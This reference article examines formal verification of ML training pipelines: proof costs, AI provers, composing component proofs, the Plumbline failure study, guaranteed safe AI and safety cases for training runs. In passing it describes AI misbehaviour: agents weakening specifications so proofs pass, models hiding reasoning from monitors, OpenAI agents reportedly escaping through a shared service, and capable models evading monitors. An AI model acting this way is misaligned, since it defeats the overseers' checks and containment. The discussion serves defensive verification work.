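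### Where the effort goes

Heiser calls the ratio of proof to code meaningless because it depends on how much the specification requires. His example is a sorting function. A first specification might require only that the output have the right length and be in increasing order, but a function that always returns 0, 1, 2 and so on would satisfy it. Also requiring every number in the output to occur in the input still isn't enough, because the function could turn [1, 0, 1] into [0, 0, 1]. The full specification requires each number to occur equally often in both lists. The proof gets longer with each specification, although the code stays the same.

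The post gives these sizes for four verified systems, in thousands of lines:

| System | Who finds the proof steps | Code | Specification | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 | people, in Isabelle | 8.5 | 4.9 | 165 |
| CertiKOS | people, in Rocq | 6.5 | 1.4 | 95 |
| SeKVM | people, in Rocq | 3.8 | 1.7 | 24 |
| Ironclad | mostly an SMT solver, through Dafny | 7.0 | 3.5 | 33 |

Heiser also cites a 2015 study by Daniel Matichuk and others, which found that the size of a proof grows with the square of the size of the statement it proves. A likely reason is invariants, which are statements that stay true throughout a program's operation. For example, a serving engine that assigns blocks of GPU memory to users' requests might have the invariant that no two requests hold the same block. Every function that assigns or releases blocks needs a proof that it preserves this invariant. With 20 functions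 and 30 invariants, there are up to 600 such proofs, and doubling both numbers raises the maximum to 2,400.

Splitting a system into independent parts avoids much of the proof work. If the effort grows with the square of the specification's size, ten equal parts take a tenth as much effort in total as one large system, not counting the proof that the parts fit together. Heiser thinks splitting wouldn't have helped with seL4, where almost everything depends on everything else and a large part of the effort went into invariants of the whole kernel. Pipeline components are often easier to separate. For example, a loss mask and a privacy sampler share no memory and can have separate proofs.

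### When the code changes

Suppose an engineer speeds up the serving engine by letting requests that begin with the same text share a block. The new code may be correct, but the invariant that no two requests hold the same block is now false. She has to replace the invariant, perhaps with one based on a count of the requests using each block, and redo every proof that relied on it, including some for functions whose code hasn't changed.

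Proofs can also break when only the prover changes. In *Developing Formally Proven Code with AI*, Ochem (2026) describes code for copying memory that he proved correct seven years earlier in SPARK, a language based on Ada. The code is unchanged and still correct, but the latest prover searches differently and no longer finds the proof. He estimated that repairing it would take several days, and put this off for years. Similarly, according to the blog Computational Complexity (2026), definitions and theorems written for one version of Lean could break in the next, so people constantly had to update the libraries until Lean's development stabilized.

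Training software changes much faster than a kernel designed to be verified. PyTorch has a new release every few months, and teams keep changing their own training code. If a team spent several years verifying one version of Megatron-LM, nobody would still be using that version when they finished. When proofs took that much work, they made sense only for things that rarely change, such as the backpropagation algorithm, a noise sampler or a certificate checker.

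Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2017), in *Provably Trustworthy Systems*, describe one way to reduce the work, which is to generate the code and its proof together. Ochem instead gave his old SPARK code to an AI agent. He calls the approach particularly effective because the code already contained specifications and much of the reasoning, all written by people. (He works for AdaCore, which sells SPARK tools.)

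### What AI provers can do with software

In 2025, AI models were still poor at proving programs correct in Lean. *VERINA* (Ye, Yan et al., 2025) contains 189 small tasks, typically with nine lines of code and four of specification. OpenAI's o3, given one attempt at each, found a valid proof for 4.9% of them. The specifications came from existing benchmarks and students on a verification course. An AI model translated some of them into Lean, and at least two researchers reviewed each task.

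A year later, companies were claiming perfect or nearly perfect scores on the same tasks. Logical Intelligence (2026) announced that its agent Aleph had reached 100%, and said the benchmark's creators had confirmed this. ZenML repeats, in its database of AI projects, a claim by the company Axiom that its prover wrote both the code and the proof for 187 of the 189 tasks.

LLMs do better in languages that pass most of the proof to an SMT solver. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, gave models a formal specification and asked for a program with a proof. The models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny and 44% in Verus, which both rely on such solvers, and on 27% in Lean. The success rate on the simpler task of completing proofs in Dafny rose from 68% to 96% in a year.

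Proofs inside a large project are harder because they depend on definitions that exist nowhere else. *VeriSoftBench* (Xin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) contains 500 theorems that developers wrote and proved for 23 open-source Lean projects, including compilers and zero-knowledge circuits. Each theorem depends, directly or indirectly, on an average of about 38 definitions and lemmas from elsewhere in its project, compared with three in Verina.

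The best model, Gemini 3 Pro, proved 41.0% of the theorems when Xin and colleagues gave it the relevant definitions and lemmas, and 34.8% when it had to find them itself. In the two largest projects, these rates fell to 17.6% and 10.9%. Failure was most closely associated with long chains of definitions, each built on the one before. Gemini 3 Pro dates from late 2025, so newer models probably do better.

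Logical Intelligence claims that Aleph scores 94% on this benchmark, against 65% for Gemini 3 Pro. But the 65% comes from a separate set of 100 tasks, in which the prover could also use earlier lemmas from the same file. Without those lemmas, Gemini scored 24 percentage points lower on the same tasks. Aleph's score probably comes from this set too, and if so, it isn't comparable with the 41.0%.

LARK's proofs are better evidence for machine learning pipelines because they cover GPU kernels from real serving software. AI agents wrote the proofs, but the specification came from the PyTorch reference operations and the researchers' definitions of the GPU instructions. Logical Intelligence also reports that Aleph is working on ArkLib, a library for cryptographic proofs used by the Ethereum Foundation, but doesn't say who reviews the specifications.

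### Millions of lines of mathematics

AI systems can now write mathematical proofs faster than teams of people can. Mathematicians wrote a detailed plan of Maryna Viazovska's eight-dimensional sphere packing proof and began translating it into Lean. An AI system called Gauss then helped finish the formalisation in five days, according to EPFL's *Prof. Viazovska's proofs of sphere packing formalized with AI*. The 24-dimensional case took two weeks and runs to more than 200,000 lines, longer than the handwritten proof of seL4. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) reports that Claude completed the formalisation of Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days, with about 14 million lines.

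The largest of these projects is Axiom's formalisation of the Stacks Project, an open reference work on algebraic geometry. Mehta reports in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics* that the company's AI agents turned about 7,654 pages into about 16 million lines of Lean, or some 2,000 lines per page. The agents worked in parallel and chose many of their own tasks.

Mathematicians wrote the original text, but the agents translated its definitions and theorems as well as its proofs. One of Axiom's own Lean experts taught the agents what good Lean looks like, and Mehta mentions no outside review. Outside review matters more here than it did for the Riemann Hypothesis, where experts only had to read a few lines. If the agents got a definition slightly wrong, later theorems that use it may still be provable, but about a different object. A wrong definition will often make some later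 theorem impossible to prove, which gives some protection. SLMath's *Building the Mathematical Library of the Future*, which describes a workshop led by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, notes that human experts still have to check whether definitions are correct.

### Will cheap proofs make verified software normal?

Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, and Martin Kleppmann, a computer scientist at Cambridge, have both argued that AI will bring formal verification into ordinary software development. Verification was rare mainly because it took experts years. AI can do much of that work, and nobody has to trust it because a proof kernel rejects any incorrect proof. In a small example in his talk *Lean*, de Moura asks Claude for a proof and Lean checks it. AI also increases the demand for proofs, since it writes more code than people can carefully review. Clark Barrett, a Stanford professor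 who co-founded a verification company, tells Metz in *Cyber Defence* that the methods behind the recent results in mathematics will also work for software.

Metz also gives the usual reply that software is much messier than mathematics and that someone must first specify how a program should behave. The Indian Express' *AI writes buggy code. A Silicon Valley startup wants to fix it* (2026) adds that "correct" is especially hard to define for something like a social media service.

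A whole chatbot is too messy to specify precisely, but this is much less of a problem for many parts of a training pipeline. A tokenizer, an all-reduce and a noise sampler have specifications as exact as most theorems. It is less clear whether humans will always have to write those specifications.

AI models can draft specifications. In Ye and colleagues' tests, o3 wrote a correct specification for 52.3% of the tasks, more than ten times its success rate with proofs. To count as correct, a specification had to accept every right output and reject every wrong one. Ye and colleagues checked this by using proofs and tests to compare each draft with a reference that people had reviewed. A new component has no such reference, but the tests still work without one.

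An AI model might draft a specification for the loss mask that omits the token that ends a reply. To test the draft, an engineer could check it against a short conversation with a correct mask, then flip each entry of the mask in turn. A good specification accepts the original and rejects every flipped version. The faulty draft would either reject the correct mask or accept the one with that token's entry flipped, so the test would expose the error even if nobody had suspected that token. The method requires at least one mask known to be correct, and it can't reveal a mistake in a situation that none of the examples contains.

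AI agents can also translate a formal statement back into plain language, so that a reader can compare it with the original. *Beyond the Library* (2026) describes a system that does this and proves small lemmas that work like unit tests. But a translation can repeat the mistake it was supposed to expose. In *AIProver* (2026), Lean checks that the formal text is well formed and that the proof has no gaps, and a separate judge decides whether the formal text matches the original.

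Failed proofs used to catch many of these errors. According to Heiser's slides, testing found 16 bugs in seL4, while verification found 160 in the C code, about 150 in the design and about 150 in the specification. When the code and the specification disagreed, the proof failed and an engineer had to work out which was wrong. This protection depends on the two being independent. An AI agent that writes both, and is rewarded when the proof passes, can make a failed proof pass by weakening the specification. Locking the specification beforehand, as Philipp does, prevents this if someone has checked it.

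So AI can do much of the drafting and testing of specifications, but I see no way around a person reading the final version.

### An estimate for 5,000 lines

At seL4's rate, a 5,000-line component would need about 97,000 lines of proof and 6.5 person-years. Heiser's slides put the cost of seL4's verification project at $6 million, or $240,000 for each of its 25 person-years. At that price, the component's proof would cost about $1.6 million in 2009 dollars. If effort grows with the square of the size, the estimate falls to about 57,000 lines and 3.8 person-years. At Ironclad's ratio, with an SMT solver finding most of the steps, the proof would be about 24,000 lines long.

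AI provers mainly reduce the cost of writing those lines. PaulHoule's *Autoformalization Project Achieves 130,000 Lines of Topology in Two Weeks* summarises a project that spent about $100 on AI models to produce 130,000 lines of formalised textbook mathematics. Proofs about software are harder, but even at a thousand times that price per line, 97,000 lines would cost only about $75,000. This assumes that the AI can finish the proof. If it gets stuck on a few of the hardest lemmas, as often happened in the largest projects in VeriSoftBench, people have to prove them, and that may take most of the time.

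AI can also look for the invariants, which took much of the effort on seL4. Nobody has to review these for correctness, because a wrong invariant makes the proof fail. The same is true of the slopes that α-CROWN finds for a neural network verifier, since a poor choice of slope makes the bounds looser but still valid.

People would still have to review the specification, which will have about 2,900 lines if it is as long relative to the code as seL4's. If two reviewers each read all of it at 100 lines a day, they would need 58 working days in total, about a quarter of a person-year, at a cost of roughly $60,000. Someone also has to decide what the component should do and may have to redesign it so that a proof is feasible. I don't expect AI provers to reduce that work nearly as much as the work of writing proofs. In *Numina Fuse*, Asher, Cao and colleagues (2026) built their software around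 human supervision for a similar reason: agents now write Lean faster than people can read it.

AI agents may help even more with maintaining proofs than with writing the first one. When engineers make a component faster without changing what it should do, the specification stays the same, so an agent can repair the proof and nobody has to read it. If they do change what it should do, someone has to review the changed lines of the specification, which could be a single sentence for a checker like the one for the loss mask.

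## From verified components to claims about the whole pipeline

Even if AI made every component proof easy to produce, a developer would still have to show that the proofs together support a claim about the whole pipeline. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists building systems from smaller verified components, starting with the hardware, as a topic that still needs research.

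Suppose one proof shows that program f turns any input with property P into an output with property Q. Another shows that program g turns any input with property Q′ into an output with property R. Running f and then g is certain to turn P into R if

Q implies Q′.

Neither proof establishes this condition. Wen and colleagues found a case where it failed in training software for the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The software had split the model over eight GPUs and summed the gradient for some of the weights, so every GPU held the total, g. A later step treated the eight copies as partial gradients and added them together, giving those weights a gradient of 8g instead of g.

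Each step could have been proved correct on its own, even though one guarantees that every GPU holds the total and the other assumes that the GPUs hold partial sums. The mismatch didn't cause a crash because a total and a partial sum are arrays of the same shape. TrainVerify avoids this problem within an execution plan by checking each stage's assumptions against the guarantees of earlier stages.

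Approximate guarantees are harder to join. If the real f is within a of the ideal one, the real g is within b of its ideal, and g stretches differences by a factor of at most L, then the combined error is at most

b + La.

If each of 100 steps adds an error of a and multiplies the earlier error by 1.1, the bound on the total error grows to about 138,000a. Combining exact guarantees introduces no error, which is one reason to prefer exact specifications wherever the component allows them.

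### From the gradient to the server

A customer might want to know that the model on a company's server is the one the declared recipe produces. The table shows the best published evidence for each part of that claim.

| Joint | What has to match | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Recipe to gradient | The backward pass returns the true derivative of the declared loss | Proved over real numbers for some models, assumed for full language models |
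| Gradient to plan | The graph in the gradient proof is the graph the plan checker starts from | Assumed |
| Original graph to plan | The split model computes the same function | Proved over real numbers, one plan at a time |
| Plan to arithmetic | The GPUs compute what the plan lists, apart from rounding | Tested, with proofs for some kernels |
| Arithmetic to run record | The recorded steps are the ones that ran | Tested, by replaying a sample of steps |
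| Run record to server | The server loads the weights that training produced | Tested |

The evidence comes from different tools applied to different software, and nobody has put it together for a single model.

The link between the gradient and the plan gets little attention because each has good proofs. George and colleagues proved their theorem about graphs defined in Lean, whereas TrainVerify takes its graph from nnScaler and rebuilds the backward pass from PyTorch's rules. No theorem connects these two kinds of graph. George and colleagues point out that one network may exist as a PyTorch program, an exported graph, a compiler's internal version, GPU code and a mathematical object in a proof, and that every conversion can change the network's meaning.

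Lu and colleagues connect the plan to the arithmetic by assuming that, once the plan is fixed, the software only has to carry out the listed operations. They judged it impractical to verify the rest of the training stack because its compilers, kernels and communication libraries are complex, change quickly and often depend on vendors' unpublished code.

Wen and colleagues test the last connection, between training and deployment, by training for one step with a learning rate of 0 and then exporting the model. The step should leave every weight unchanged, so the exported weights must match the original checkpoint bit for bit. They also compare the behavior of a server running the exported model with one running the original. On its own, the learning-rate test would not catch an exporter that discarded the trained weights and copied the original file. A checker could rule this out by converting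 the exported model from a real training run back to the training format and comparing it with the weights in memory.

Two of the connections between components are assumed to hold and three have been tested, so the customer can be told only that the server runs the declared model if the two graphs agree, the libraries work, and the other conditions hold. This claim is weaker than "verified", but an engineer can use its conditions to decide where to look when something goes wrong.

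### What Plumbline found

Plumbline, a system Wen and colleagues built at Amazon, gives some idea of how often these connections between components fail. In September and October 2026, the team used it on five models and three training frameworks (AutoModel, Megatron-SWIFT and Miles). It found 61 problems, 32 of them silent, meaning the run continued without an error while its loss fell.

Each check compares part of a run with a reference that the code under test didn't produce. The reference may be a file from the model's official release, the framework's declared settings, a result known from a formula, a separate implementation, or state the run saved earlier. Most comparisons are exact. For example, before loading a checkpoint, Plumbline fills every parameter with NaN, so any parameter the loader skips is easy to see.

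Gradients can't match exactly, because of rounding. Plumbline trains the first few layers of the model for one step and compares the gradient g with a reference gradient, g_ref, from the model's own published code, usually the Hugging Face version. The reference runs in 32-bit arithmetic on a CPU, with each document processed alone, so it shares no GPU kernel or splitting code with the framework. For each component, such as attention, the error is

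s = ‖g − g_ref‖ / ‖g_ref‖,

where ‖g‖ is the length of g. The check fails if

s > 4 · max(F₁, F₂).

F₁ is the difference between two runs of the same unchanged recipe, and F₂ is the difference between the reference code's results in 16-bit and 32-bit arithmetic. If F₁ is 0.5% and F₂ is 1%, an error of up to 4% passes.

If a fault makes a component's entire gradient eight times too large, the relative error is 700% and the gradient easily fails the numerical check. But if the affected weights account for only 0.5% of the gradient's length, the error is 3.5% and the fault passes. An equivalence proof has no error threshold because it compares formulas instead of rounded numbers.

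Wen and colleagues report that the error never exceeded 3.44 times the noise in runs with no known defect, and was at least 4.35 times the noise in steps that had a known defect and failed. The first figure shows that the limit of 4 times the noise rarely fails a good run, though the margin is small. The second is less informative because it covers only steps that failed, so it had to be above 4. It can't show how many defects produce errors below the limit.

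Wen and colleagues group the 61 problems into seven patterns but don't consider which ones a proof would have caught. The last column below is this reference's own sorting, based on their descriptions and on the proofs and tools in the earlier sections.

| Failure pattern | Problems | Silent | Would a proof have caught them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens or loss masks differ from the official release | 12 | 11 | A small verified checker could, but nobody has built one |
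| Layers fail when split, packed or run with other kernels | 14 | 6 | Some of them, with existing tools |
| Failures at particular sequence lengths | 9 | 1 | Mostly not |
| Optimiser updates lost or misapplied | 7 | 4 | Mostly not |
| Resumed state differs from the checkpoint | 5 | 5 | A small verified checker could, but nobody has built one |
| Conversion alters the checkpoint | 10 | 5 | A small verified checker could, but nobody has built one |
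| Jobs on several machines hang or fail to start | 4 | 0 | No |

Existing proof tools are most useful for layers that fail when split across devices. TrainVerify should reject the plan that added up the same gradient twice, but it would first need a graph with lineage, which Megatron-LM, a common source of problems, doesn't record. TrainVerify would also miss an error in a new kind of layer if the framework implements the layer wrongly in both the split and unsplit versions, whereas Plumbline takes its reference from the official release.

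The lost updates show how a proof over real numbers can hold while training fails. One run stored its weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with eight significant binary digits, and used a learning rate of 0.000005. Near 0.02, neighbouring numbers in this format are about 0.00012 apart. The optimiser, AdamW, typically moves a weight by about the learning rate, so the new value rounds back to the old one. Of the sampled weights that should have changed in a step, 92% stayed the same, and the loss looked normal. Every addition was correct by the rules of the format, so to catch this failure, a specification would have to limit the error relative to the update instead of the weight.

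Failures at particular row lengths mostly come from resource limits. In one, an attention operation needed memory that grew with the square of the row length, and a run with rows of up to 4,914 tokens tried to allocate hundreds of gigabytes at once. A theorem about what the operation computes would still have been true.

The three patterns marked for a small checker have simple, exact specifications and contain 27 of the 61 problems, including 21 of the 32 silent ones. In one case, the software that loaded gpt-oss-20b transposed a weight matrix in each of its 32 experts. The matrices are square, so transposing them did not change their shapes. The loss started at 17.08 instead of 1.48, then fell, and the run passed the checks for stable training. A checker could have caught the error just by requiring that entry (i, j) of each loaded matrix equal entry (i, j) of the released one.

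Plumbline used ordinary, unproved code to find these problems, which suggests that much of the benefit comes from writing down the specification and finding an independent reference. Proving the checker correct would add assurance that the comparison has no bugs and works on untested inputs. This gain is modest for a comparison of two matrices but larger for a loss mask, where tool calls, reasoning blocks and odd messages make errors in the checker more likely.

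These counts aren't failure rates for training in general. All five models are mixture-of-experts models, most of them recent releases, and the counts leave out any failures Plumbline missed. For example, it had no reference code for the layers of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, so it didn't assess whether their gradients were correct.

### Guaranteed safe AI

All the claims so far have been about software. Dalrymple and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose proving things about an AI system's effects on the world. Their approach has three parts. A world model describes how the system's surroundings behave, a safety specification describes which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier shows that the system meets the specification in that model. The result may be a bound on a probability,

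Pr[the specification is violated] ≤ p,

calculated within the world model.

Suppose an AI system controls the drain of a 100-litre water tank. In the world model, 0 to 3 litres flow in each minute, and an open drain removes 5. The specification is that the tank never overflows. Each minute the AI decides whether to open the drain, but a small program, called a gatekeeper, overrides it and opens the drain whenever the level is 95 litres or more. If the level is below 95, it can rise by at most 3 litres in the next minute, so it stays under 98, and if it is 95 or more, it falls by at least 2. A tank that starts below 95 litres therefore never reaches 98, whatever the AI decides.

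This argument requires no proof about the AI, just as checking a certificate requires no proof about the program that searched for it. But the conclusion depends on the world model. If we can only show that the inflow exceeds 3 litres with a probability of at most one in a million each minute, then the probability that it does so at least once in a year of 525,600 minutes is at most about 53%. If the bound for each minute is one in a billion, the bound for the year is about 0.05%.

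In a 2023 paper, Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro made the stronger claim that provably safe systems are the only path to controllable artificial general intelligence. They expected AI to do most of the work of finding the proofs.

### Objections and replies

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, objects that a proof needs a complete set of rules to reason from, which physics, chemistry and biology lack. Even with such rules, he argues, it would be hard to get sufficiently accurate models and data about the real situation. These problems matter little for a water tank but a great deal for a claim such as "this model will never help anyone to start an epidemic", which would require a model of viruses, laboratories and people.

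Dalrymple and colleagues don't require a complete model of the world. The necessary detail depends on the specification and on how people will use the system, and the model can use conservative assumptions where the facts are uncertain. The tank's model assumes a flow of up to 3 litres a minute even if 1 is normal, and it can leave out the weather if rain can't get in. This reply seems right for systems with a few known connections to their surroundings. But a chatbot affects the world through whatever its readers do next, and a conservative model would have to allow for nearly any action they might take, which would leave the verifier able to prove very little.

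In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds makes the related complaint that the framework only moves the problem, because someone now has to convince him that the world model matches the real world closely enough. He would rather spend the time asking directly what could go wrong.

Another objection is that nobody can state harm formally. "The model doesn't manipulate people" lacks the precision of "the tank doesn't overflow", and even an exact simulation of the world wouldn't determine which outcomes count as manipulation. One suggestion is to bound how much the system raises the probability of a harmful outcome compared with doing nothing. This avoids blaming the system for harms that would have happened anyway, but the verifier still needs a definition of a harmful outcome.

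The remaining objection is that a system may leave the conditions its proof assumed. For example, a pipe may burst and deliver 8 litres a minute. Engineers can add a monitor that compares measurements with the world model and, when they don't match, switches to a simple backup controller that might close the inlet. However, the monitor can detect only what it measures, and a flow meter won't detect a crack in the tank.

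Tegmark and Omohundro's main reply to sceptics is that powerful AI systems will attack infrastructure, on people's behalf or for their own goals, and will look for any gap that tests have missed. They argue that only a proof can cover every attack available to a given class of adversary. The faults that AI systems found in proof kernels in the summer of 2026 support the first part of this argument. But the argument shows why guarantees would be valuable, not that they are possible. AI has become very good at finding proofs, but it is much less clear that it has made the world easier to describe.

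The objection about the world model mostly doesn't apply to pipeline proofs. People invented operations such as all-reduce and loss masking, so these have a complete set of rules. The objection applies only where a proof relies on a description of the hardware. Such assumptions can be false, as the seL4 developers discovered with processor caches, but processors, unlike epidemics, have manuals that describe how they work.

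The lack of a formal definition of harm doesn't affect these proofs either, as long as nobody presents them as evidence that a model is harmless. Hatfield-Dodds is right that verification moves the problem, and in a pipeline the problem moves to the specification. This is an improvement when the specification is a sentence about which tokens count, because two people can read it in a minute and test it against an example.

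The objection that a system may leave the conditions its proof assumes applies fully here. KernelArmor's results depend on how large an input the specification allows, and a privacy bound fails if the data loader forms batches differently from the way the formula assumes. The gradient that came out eight times too large is another example, where one component broke the assumptions of the next.

### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

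The largest publicly funded test of these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a programme that David Dalrymple started in 2024 at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). It aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and so to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through gatekeepers.

ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) explains that general AI models improved faster than the programme had expected. Dalrymple therefore dropped the plan to develop specialised AI systems for the programme's tools and decided to expand the tools themselves. Nora Ammann, now the programme's director, writes in its revised plan, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), that £18 million moved from AI training to tools and that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now focuses on making society more resilient,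 beginning with cybersecurity.

This brings it much closer to proofs that already work. Ammann's precedent is HACMS, a project of the US defence research agency DARPA. In that project, professional testers mounted sustained attacks on real systems, including a helicopter, and verified components such as seL4 withstood them. The tools under development include a database that accepts a statement only if it comes with a proof, and methods that let a few people review the specifications while many AI agents write the proofs.

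Ammann also discusses the connections between parts of the pipeline. Someone who receives a proof from another organisation needs good reason to believe that it applies to the system in front of them. She expects zero-knowledge proofs and trusted hardware to help, but says that adapting them will take more research.

The programme ends in late 2027. It took applications for another round of projects until 31 October 2026, and according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page it expects to fund only a small number. Guarantees for AI that acts in the physical world are still on its list of later applications. But its own supporters changed the plan two years in, which is some evidence that the critics were right about the near term. Ammann, though, attributes the change to the speed of AI progress and the politics, not to technical difficulty.

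### Safety cases for training runs

A proof needs a formal conclusion, but a decision about whether to train or release a model can rest on a broader argument. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a particular context. Safety-critical industries have long used such arguments, and *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) adapted them to advanced AI. A developer might argue that the model is too weak to cause a catastrophe, that controls would prevent one, that the model can be trusted, or, for much more powerful systems, that credible AI advisers judge it safe.

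On 28 September 2026, two months after its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI proposed something similar for training. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. By 18 November, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI had introduced safety cases and required a model to pass a safety review before moving from research to internal use, or from there to public release.

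The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* summarises the September guidelines, which cover alignment training, containment and monitoring, and apply only to reinforcement learning. Most of the measures are reviews, attacks by test teams and monitors, but several contain a requirement precise enough for formal proof.

One guideline is that automated graders shouldn't see the model's written reasoning, because the model might then learn to hide its intentions from the monitors that read it. If r is the reasoning and a is the answer with the recorded actions, the requirement is that

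score(r, a) = score(r′, a) for all r, r′ and a.

This is noninterference, the property that isolation proofs use for confidentiality. A short wrapper that passes only the answer a to the grader would satisfy it, and the proof would be easy. But if the model copies its reasoning into the answer, the grader will still receive that reasoning.

Another guideline is to keep tamper-proof transcripts of what agents did. A gate could record each tool call before letting it run, and a proof could establish that no call runs without an earlier entry and that no entry ever changes. OpenAI also wants an alert to pause the run automatically. The specification might require that no new step begins after an alert until a person allows it. Whether the monitor raises an alert when it should is a statistical question that needs experiments. For containment, the safety case could use a verified hypervisor and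 a checker that follows every network connection from the agent, but it would also need an argument that the list of connections is complete.

How much such a proof improves the safety case depends on what else could go wrong. Suppose reviewers put the chance of an escape during a run at 0.1% through a flaw in the isolation software, 2% through a badly configured service and 0.5% through a stolen password. The total chance is then at most 2.6%. Proving the isolation software correct would lower it to about 2.5%, while reliably checking the configuration would lower it to 0.6%. These numbers are invented, but OpenAI's agents did escape through a shared service.

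Safety cases also combine layers of protection, but multiplying the layers' failure rates can understate the combined risk. If the sandbox fails in 1% of runs and the monitor misses 5% of escapes in tests, the chance of an unnoticed escape is 0.05%, provided that the 5% also holds for models able to escape. Such models may be much better than average at deceiving a monitor, so a miss rate measured on weaker models could be far too low. A proof of isolation doesn't have this weakness, because under its assumptions it covers every program inside the sandbox.
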